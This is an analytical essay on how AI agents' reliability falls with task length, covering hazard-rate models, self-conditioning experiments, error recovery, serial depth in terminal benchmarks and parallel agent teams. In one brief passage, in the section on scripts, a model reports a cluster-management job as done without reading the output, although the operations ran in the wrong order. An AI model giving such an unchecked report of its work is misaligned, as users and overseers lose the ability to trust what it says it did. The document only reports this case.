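Another reply is that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this properly because, although METR examined the company's internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes one result that METR could publish: Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. That figure measures only the rate of improvement on such tasks, so it can't be used to answer Naam. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, but this includes work done under human supervision and isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

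A lead large enough to close the gap seems unlikely, because the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a factor of two of one another in the *WeirdML* results from early 2026. Still, Naam is right that Anthropic could settle the question by publishing figures like OpenAI's.

The most important difference may be that METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take. For a task from a researcher's daily work, that may well mean somebody who already knows the code. The 12-fold gap at 50% success falls within the 5-to-18-fold difference between newcomers and maintainers on METR's own code changes, so whose time is counted could in principle explain the whole gap. However, METR's comparison was small, and OpenAI's agents may have had access to notes and code that METR's newcomers did not.

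If that explanation is right, METR's chart can be accurate, but OpenAI's figures are still the better guide for a company planning what to hand over to agents, even though the mix of tasks behind them changes. OpenAI's figures make it hard to defend forecasts that treat benchmark hours as hours of ordinary research work. They don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks or that agents have stopped improving at real tasks.

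## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. METR's logistic curve describes how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that every step has the same small risk of error, and a single error makes the whole task fail.

### Independent steps

Suppose a task takes n steps and an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. If any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. Setting p^H equal to a chosen success rate s gives the length H at which success drops to that rate:

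H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the per-step error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this formula to argue that slowing progress on short tasks can hide fast progress on long ones.

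The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, that all steps are equally hard and that the agent never corrects a mistake, none of which is true for real agents.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR's data record human time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays exponentially:

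S(t) = 2^(-t/h)

Here t is the human completion time and h is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

In this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the half-life.

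Ord found that this curve fitted Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, while the simpler curve predicts about a third. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

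Success rates for the people METR timed fell more slowly than they would under a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. The data may also combine people of different ability, which would make the curve fall more slowly too.

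### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(-(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as t grows, and if k is above 1, it rises. At k = 0.6, each doubling of t lowers the hazard by about a quarter.

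Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but k showed no clear trend. Hamilton concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

Ord agreed, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he gave up the constant-hazard model because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model.

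The table compares the two models with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The logistic column uses a slope of 0.86, as in the earlier example.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 2 hours |
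| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |

The Weibull curve gives a lower success rate than the constant-hazard curve on short tasks, but more than three times its success rate at four times the half-life. The Weibull and logistic curves are much harder to tell apart. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven of 14 models and the logistic curve for the other seven.

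### Easy and hard tasks

METR's data record whether an agent passed each task, but not when it went wrong. The falling hazard implied by a value of k below 1 therefore comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, so it does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Average success falls to 50% at about three hours. A constant hazard with that three-hour half-life would give 6% success at 12 hours, but the average is still 30%, because the agent completes most of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. The risk of failure calculated from the averages alone drops from 27% in the first hour to 4% in the thirteenth, although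 it stays constant within each task.

METR's tasks do differ this much, which helps explain why GPT-5 always solved some of the tasks near its horizon and always failed others. Newer models show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a 2026 benchmark of business workflows, ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts and passed 47% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would have passed about one task in 50,000 all 20 times.

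Ord mentioned the mixture problem in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao worked it out mathematically in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, which includes most of METR's, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same is true of any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the best models.

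Hamilton's result still helps predict success on tasks of a given length. But finding out whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task requires following individual runs or repeating the same task.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan, so they supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model got a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

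The main test used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. One early mistake that made every later total wrong therefore can't explain the decline.

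Larger models lasted many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote helped only slightly.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

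Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the number of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes will probably continue with more of them.

Making models larger fixed only the decline caused by task length. The largest models tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse when it had some.

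Thinking, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to think were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also note that the models' earlier reasoning is removed from the conversation, which may help the models treat each turn as a fresh problem.

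Two other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous answers helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking soon filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, but this works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is rarely true of other tasks.

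Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be 99.99% and Gemini's 99.81%, less than 0.2 percentage points apart.

Those scores are now out of date, and self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem for current agents, which usually reason before they act. It may still matter in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read logs of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These judgments are subjective, and a log can't show that one mistake caused the next. The same caution applies to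 the agent that announced 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner.

Errors may also carry over from one task to another. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that stores lessons from past runs can follow a mistaken rule and then derive the same rule again from the record of its actions.

### A ledger of 400 steps

A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), suggests that different parts of a task go wrong in different ways. In its experiment, Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and recognize whether the record's code had appeared before.

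In 20 runs, the counter was never wrong, and the error rate for addition stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step. The risk of a first mistake in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. This was partly because the later steps were harder, with some codes now reappearing after 150 or 300 steps. The model also began to mistake new codes for old ones. When a code reappeared after only 5 or 40 steps, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on. A rising error rate can therefore reflect a harder task rather than a deteriorating model.

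Serval also changed the counter in the model's history to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each new message included the last correct value, the model returned to the right count within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

This is different from self-conditioning, because the model made no further mistakes. It always added one to the previous number, so each new count would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, even though every later line was wrong.

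### Rising within a run, falling across tasks

Hamilton's falling hazard is compatible with the rising error rates in these experiments, because the hazard can fall across a mixture of easy and hard tasks even when it rises within each task. Zhao gives an example in which the same logistic curve fits tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards, where each case assumes a different spread of difficulty.

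Repeating each task can help tell these cases apart. If an agent's hazard is constant within every task, its chance of passing a task four times in a row equals its chance of passing a single run of a task four times as long with the same hazard. If the mix of difficulties is also the same at every length, the agent will pass all four runs half the time on tasks a quarter as long as its ordinary 50% horizon.

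With a falling hazard, most of the risk comes early, so shortening a task removes little of it. The four-run horizon would then be much shorter than a quarter of the single-run horizon, at about a tenth for k = 0.6. With a rising hazard, it would be longer than a quarter.

Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found that the four-run horizon was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. This suggests a rising hazard, with k around 1.6.

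Zhao's own analysis, which uses pairs of runs, led to more cautious conclusions. It found no significant evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, it pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. But in the newer Time Horizon 1.1 data, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

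Runs may also have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared technical fault, which would make a hazard appear to rise. Even if the effect is real, it could arise because tasks become harder for an agent faster than their human time grows, without any change in risk during a run. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because they never include the same task at several lengths.

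On current evidence, hazards across tasks seem to fall mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. There is no good evidence that agents become more reliable as a run goes on, and some evidence that they become less reliable.

### Recovering from errors

The independent-steps formula assumes that any error makes the task fail, but agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Agents recovered from 55% of their errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps in desktop tasks or three in web tasks, although a few took dozens.

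Recovery rates differ between models. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%, though both models are now old. *ReflectPO* (2026) found a much lower rate of 19% for the small Qwen3-8B on tasks involving conversation and tool use, but the different tasks make the rates hard to compare directly.

Recovering from errors can extend an agent's horizon as much as improving its accuracy can. If an agent makes errors at rate e per step and corrects a share r of them, its rate of fatal errors is e(1 − r). At 99% accuracy per step without recovery, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. Correcting 66% of errors would extend it to about 200 steps. Correcting 90% would extend it to 693, the same as raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. This calculation overestimates the horizon because it ignores the extra steps that recovery takes and the new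 errors an agent might make during them.

Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. Uncorrected errors therefore don't always cause failure. These figures don't show how much recovery itself contributes, because easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely.

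After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. If so, a mistake that an agent has fixed may be useful to keep in the conversation, unlike the uncorrected mistakes in the running-sum experiment. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix.

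Feedback probably makes a large difference. In the running-sum experiment, the model got no signal that a total was wrong, whereas a programming agent can see that its code has crashed or failed a test. An agent can still notice an error too late to undo it easily. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) addresses this by saving the agent's context and the state of its environment at intervals, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and keep information about what went wrong. This raised success rates on long tasks, but it works only in an environment that the software can restore, and it can't reverse actions such as sending an email.

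### Why a 50% horizon says little about 99% reliability

An agent that fails often may still be useful to a person who has to check every result. But some work is only worth handing over if the agent almost never fails. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa puts the success rate needed for some tasks at 98% or more, where reliability is critical and results are hard to check.

The 50% horizon alone is not enough to work out such a horizon. For the ten-hour agent in the table, the 99% horizon ranges from 31 seconds to 9 minutes, depending on the curve. The gap was even wider in Ord's comparison of the fitted curves, where the 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve but considered the true figure deeply uncertain.

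The choice of curve also affects forecasts. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord's constant-hazard model implied that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would make it about three years at the same doubling time. Both estimates assume that the shape of the curve won't change as agents improve.

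An agent may not have a 99% horizon. If it fails 2% of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as misreading an instruction, it can't reach 99% success at any length, though its 50% horizon would barely change. METR's data contain failures on very easy tasks. One of the alternative curves that Barry tried for METR therefore caps success at 99.5%, a cap inspired by research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks.

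Faulty tests create the same problem. Kwa estimates that measuring the horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. It would take that many because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row.

A model's average success rate also doesn't show how consistently it passes each task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 18% on all 20. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on passing all 20. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

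Testing an agent directly on a recurring job removes the need to choose a curve, but a few successes aren't enough to show that the agent is reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

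## Counting actions and counting the steps that must happen in order

Predicting failure from the number of steps requires counting the steps, and benchmarks count them differently, so the same run can have several lengths. Most of these counts also don't distinguish a task that requires the agent to observe the environment fifty times from one that a single script could finish.

### What benchmarks count as a step

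A step can be a tool call, a turn or an interaction with the environment. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts interactions. Its benchmark places agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent submits pairs of five-letter sequences, sees what five hidden rules turn them into, and then has to describe the rules. In another, it crossbreeds alien organisms to work out how they inherit traits. Checking the current state, taking notes and running Python code do not count as steps.

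This exclusion leaves much of what the agents do uncounted. When every model had to take 50 steps in the sequence task, GLM-4.5 averaged 54 tool calls and Qwen3-235B averaged 99. In the genetics task, Kimi K2 made about 54 calls over 25 steps and DeepSeek-V3 made about 71. The rule suits the benchmark's purpose because it gives each model the same number of experiments. But an agent can also make mistakes in its notes and calculations, so the official count is a poor measure of how many chances it had to fail.

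The stopping rule also matters. When Luo and colleagues let the models decide when to finish, all five stopped the sequence task after only 18 to 25 tool calls on average. In *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark of device control, five models by contrast often kept interacting after they had done enough to achieve the goal. When every run was cut off at turn ten and the simulation continued, the share of goals achieved was 19 to 45 percentage points higher than the share the agents had completed in runs they ended themselves by turn ten.

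The harness also changes the count. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model at most 24 turns per run. With its full history available, the model made no more than twice as many tool calls as a reference run in all ten attempts. When the harness cut the history to a fifth or a tenth of its length, the model exceeded that limit every time because it repeated calls to recover lost information. Most runs reached the 24-turn limit either way, so counting turns would not have shown the difference.

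The amount of text a harness displays can also change how many actions a task takes. The harness behind SETA, a collection of machine-generated terminal tasks, shows the model at most 1,000 characters of output after a command, while another harness, terminus-2, shows 10,000 bytes. An agent can read a full 10,000-character log in one turn with terminus-2, but needs at least ten commands with SETA's harness.

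Taking more steps doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. The reference solutions in *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, average 112 tool calls. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 118 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 191, yet they succeeded equally often. Almost all of DeepSeek's extra calls were lookups, and it made about as many calls to carry out business operations as the reference solutions did. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 216 calls and succeeded once in 150 runs. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) also found no consistent relationship between coding agents' average turns and their scores.

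### One script or fifty turns

Suppose an agent has to change the same setting in fifty configuration files. It can open and edit them one at a time, which takes at least fifty turns, or write a loop that changes them all in one turn. The task and the result are the same either way.

A script can also handle many steps that depend on one another. Huang and colleagues showed this with three kinds of small test tasks, each limited to three turns. The first had ten independent steps. The second had ten steps that each needed the previous answer, but all the instructions were in a plain file from the start. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 runs on these tasks because they could write a program that passed each answer to the next step. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through the steps a turn or two at a time and passed none.

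In the third kind, the answer to each step was the key that decrypted the next instruction. No model passed a six-step version in three turns, since a model can't write code for an instruction it hasn't seen. A dependency between two steps therefore doesn't force an extra turn unless the model must read something unpredictable before deciding what to do.

Taking fewer turns doesn't mean a model does less work. On real tasks that a model could pass in a single turn, it wrote about twice as many tokens in that turn as in a run without a turn limit. Across the turn limits, successful runs contained about as many command lines as runs without one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model reasons about the environment instead of looking at it.

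Sending several commands at once can go wrong when they must run in order. In one task, GPT-6 Luna had to carry out five operations in order on Pacemaker, a program that manages clusters of Linux servers. It sent all five commands at once. The first paused for confirmation and read the commands that followed as input, so the log recorded the operations in the wrong order. Without reading the output, the model reported that the job was done.

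### Work and serial depth

Huang and colleagues replace the single count with two measures, work and serial depth. They define work (W*) as the smallest number of command lines that could complete the task, including each line of any file the agent has to write. They assume the environment is known, so work excludes exploration and recovery from surprises.

Serial depth, which they call depth and write D*, has the formal definition

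D* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e)

Here π is a strategy for choosing commands from what the agent has seen so far, e is a possible starting state, and n(π, e) is the number of turns the strategy takes from that state. The starting states differ only in details the instruction doesn't specify, such as file contents, software versions and default settings, so the agent can't tell them apart before it acts.

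Each strategy has a worst case over these states, and D* is the length of the shortest one. Without the worst case, the definition would be useless, because some strategy always happens to contain the right port number, version and fix, and it could finish many tasks in one turn by luck.

For example, suppose an agent must connect a program to a database that listens on one of two ports. A script can try the first port and, if that fails, the second, so the uncertainty adds no turns. But if the connection fails with an error the script doesn't handle, the model has to read the error before it can respond, which takes another turn.

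D* counts rounds of interaction, including some that have little to do with logical dependence. An agent may take extra turns to read a long output or wait for a slow command because the harness limits how much it shows and how long it waits. The maximum length of a model's reply can also add turns.

### Estimating depth with turn limits

Nobody can check every possible strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by experiment. They tell an agent that it has at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, advise it to combine commands, and stop it when it reaches the limit. Their estimate, D, is the smallest limit at which the agent passes.

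DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempts each task twice without a turn limit. If it passes, it tries the limits below the number of turns it used, starting with the smallest, with up to two runs at each. GLM-5.3-Flash then tries any limits below DeepSeek's estimate, so it can only lower the estimate. The estimate of work, W, is the number of lines in the task's reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments.

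The agent needs to be told about the limit, because otherwise it has no reason to economize. *BizAgentBench* applied limits to finished runs and counted a success only if the agent had stayed within them. Success fell from 43% to 27% at twice the reference number of tool calls, and to less than 1% at 1.2 times. These drops are weak evidence of how many calls the tasks require, since GLM-5.3-Flash did equally well with close to the reference number.

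### The audit of 734 tasks

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 734 tasks from six collections. Language models generated the tasks in four of the collections, and people wrote or reviewed the tasks in the other two. The figures below cover only the 401 tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved. The last row shows a set that Huang and colleagues built to be deep.

| Collection | Solved tasks | Median turns without a limit | Median D | Share with D of 3 or less | Median W (lines) |
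|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax (generated) | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 58 |
| FACET (generated) | 53 | 7 | 2 | 92% | 204 |
| SETA (generated) | 91 | 5 | 1 | 98% | 25 |
| RST (generated) | 58 | 7 | 2 | 79% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (human) | 37 | 8 | 1 | 89% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified (human) | 68 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Huang and colleagues' set | 54 | 45 | 40 | 0% | 315 |

Of the 296 solved generated tasks, 278 (94%) passed within three turns. In TMax and SETA, a model could pass nearly nine in ten without reading any output. TMax reports an average length of 16.3 turns, but most of its tasks are closer to writing one program than to sustained interaction.

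The human collections weren't much deeper. About 10% of their solved tasks had a depth of five or more, compared with 6% of the generated ones, even though the generated tasks had four times as much work (a median of 68 lines against 17). Generating longer tasks has mostly meant adding operations. In the few deep human tasks, agents spent their turns waiting for slow commands, reading long outputs and recovering from mistakes caused by an old interface, an unexpected default or a truncated file.

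When turns are not limited, the number of turns an agent takes indicates little about a task's depth, the number of steps that must happen in order. Of the 170 tasks that took DeepSeek between six and ten turns, 96 had a depth of one.

### Depth and difficulty

A measure of length is more useful if longer tasks are also harder. Huang and colleagues used rank partial correlation to compare D with the pass rates of other models. This method replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely two variables move together when a third is held constant. A result of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means pass rates always fall as depth rises.

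With work held constant, the correlation between depth and pass rate was −0.31 on the 105 solved human-curated tasks, −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, and −0.29 on the new deep tasks (95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.02). With depth held constant, the number of turns DeepSeek took had no detectable relationship with the pass rate (+0.06, interval −0.18 to +0.26). So the unlimited turn count seems to add information about the model's habits but little about the task.

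Depth also agreed with human judgments of difficulty. Terminal-Bench's task writers rated each task easy, medium or hard, and those ratings had a correlation of +0.55 with depth after accounting for work.

These effects are real but moderate. With a correlation of −0.31, depth explains only about a tenth of the variation in ranks that remains after accounting for work. When Huang and colleagues split the human tasks into four groups, only the group with both high work and a depth of at least two was harder than the rest. Only 11 of these 105 tasks had a depth of five or more, so the result mostly shows that it matters whether a task requires any feedback. The evidence that forty sequential turns are harder than twenty comes only from the deep set, where the confidence interval nearly includes zero.

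Difficulty could inflate the depth estimate, because a model that often fails may need a higher limit before it happens to pass. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the tasks that DeepSeek had passed in both unlimited runs. The correlations became slightly stronger, between −0.39 and −0.43, so chance failures probably don't explain them.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

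The largest gap is that unsolved tasks have no depth estimate. DeepSeek failed 333 of the 734 tasks, including about three quarters of those from FACET and RST, and deep tasks may well be overrepresented among the failures. The 94% therefore doesn't describe the generated collections as a whole. Of all 610 generated tasks in the sample, 278 (46%) are known to be shallow.

The audit also left out tasks that needed graphics processors, large downloads or long builds. Some of these would probably have been deep, if only because the agent would have had to wait.

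The estimates that do exist can be too high or too low. A model that is bad at combining commands makes a task look deeper than it is. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate for 40 of the 160 existing tasks it attempted, and a third model might lower others. Some estimates in the deep set also look high, because GPT-6.1 Sol's successful runs there averaged 34 turns with no limit. However, it may have passed mainly the shallower tasks. The limits are also coarse. One task has an estimate of 40 because DeepSeek passed it in 37 turns and neither model passed it in 20.

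Experiments can also underestimate D*, because D* is the worst case over many starting states and each experiment uses only one. A model that correctly guesses the version or default setting can skip a look that a careful strategy would need. A model that saw a public task during training could do the same, which would make a deep task appear shallow.

Finally, the method assumes that an agent can put many commands into one reply. This is natural in a terminal, but an agent that operates a website by clicking often can't choose the next click until the page has loaded. The same task may therefore require many more sequential steps in a browser than through a programming interface.

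### A hundred edits and a chain of ten faults

Two hypothetical tasks show how much the measures can differ. In one, an agent must correct a different factual error in each of a hundred short documents. In the other, it must start a server that has ten faults, each hidden until the agent fixes the one before it. If a person needs three minutes per document and half an hour per fault, both tasks take five hours.

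Correcting the 100 documents takes 100 operations once the agent knows what is wrong. An agent that opens and edits them one by one uses 200 turns. It could instead print them all, then make every correction with a single script. If each document is 2,000 bytes long and the harness shows 10,000 bytes per turn, the agent needs 20 turns to read the documents and one to edit them, for a total of 21.

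The server needs only ten fixes and a start, which makes 11 operations. But the agent first has to start the server and read the error. It can then fix that fault and restart the server in the same turn, which reveals the next error. If the agent can't foresee any of the faults, it needs 11 turns, however well it writes scripts.

| | A hundred corrections | A chain of ten faults |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 5 hours | 5 hours |
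| Operations when the state is known | 100 | 11 |
| Turns with one command each | 200 | 21 |
| Fewest turns for one agent | 21 | 11 |
| Fewest turns for ten agents | 3 | 11 |

If ten agents split the documents, each has ten to correct, which takes two turns to read them and one to edit them. Ten agents working on the server would all see the same first error. With ten copies of the server, they could try different fixes at once, which saves time when the right fix is hard to find, but they still couldn't start on the second fault until one of them had fixed the first.

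Under Huang and colleagues' definition, the documents are the deeper task, with 21 turns against 11, because depth includes reading time, even though several agents could divide the reading. The definition works for a single agent with a terminal, but measuring what a team could do requires separating turns that must wait for new information from turns that only get through a lot of text.

Real tasks can resemble the chain of faults. In one of the deep tasks, an agent builds and packages a plugin for a virtual private network. Copying a component into the folder for the installed version seems to work, but the program looks for it elsewhere, which the agent discovers only when it tries to load the component. Later parts of the task use the corrected files. Small differences in reliability compound over such a chain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the parts it reached and passed all six parts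 in 47% of its runs. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 74% and 16%.

### A thousand one-hour problems

Human completion time, like a count of operations, can be large just because a task has many independent parts. A person would need a thousand hours to solve a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, but METR treats this as a one-hour task done a thousand times because many people or agents could easily share the problems. It treats searching for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way. METR's typical long task is more like the faulty server, where each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

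By this rule, the hundred corrections count as a three-minute task repeated, while the server remains a five-hour task. That seems right for measuring how long an agent can sustain a line of work. Delegating all hundred corrections may still be unsafe, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with every document.

The rule is harder to apply to large projects, which usually mix steps that must happen in order with work that can be done in parallel. METR's tasks are all self-contained, but METR notes that most of the months-long tasks people do require collaboration. If ten people finish a project in six months, it contains 60 months of human work, but no chain of steps longer than six months. A statement that an agent can do "60 months of work" would leave unclear whether it means the total amount of work or the length of the longest chain.

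### What more agents can shorten

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the largest possible speedup when some work can be shared and the rest can't:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

S is how many times faster the work gets, p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of agents. Suppose a project has 100 equally long steps, of which 80 are independent and 20 must happen in order. One agent needs 100 units of time. Four agents need 20 units for the ordered steps and 20 for the rest, so they are 2.5 times as fast. Sixteen agents are four times as fast. No number of agents can be more than five times as fast, because the ordered steps still take 20 units.

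*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had to complete 20 small programming subtasks, which the researchers assigned in advance. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent; in the mixed version, ten formed a chain; and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. For five agents, the law allows speedups of up to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively.

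The results followed that order, with parallel tasks gaining most and serial tasks gaining almost nothing. But even on parallel tasks, the speedup was about 2.2 across team sizes, significantly below the law's limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short.

How much of a task can run in parallel also depends on the tools available. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. While many tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

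Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could search different files. With GCC as a reliable comparison, the agents could work on many bugs separately instead of one after another, even though the kernel hadn't changed. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those required more tests.

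### What splitting a task costs

Amdahl's law does not account for the overhead of sharing work. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents divide the subtasks among themselves, the median speedup across all team sizes and tasks fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote work that a teammate had finished, and began subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

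The one advantage of self-organized teams was that agents could take over a slow teammate's remaining work. This cut the average wait for the slowest member from 2.6 to 1.4 seconds per round, but did little to offset the overhead of coordination.

The subtasks were small and the models are now several generations old, so current agents may lose less time on larger projects. But some of the lost time comes from how the team is organized. Twenty agents that all communicate with one another need 190 connections, while a leader with 19 helpers needs only 19. *Building a C compiler* used no leader. Agents claimed subtasks by writing lock files, which worked well enough for a team of 16.

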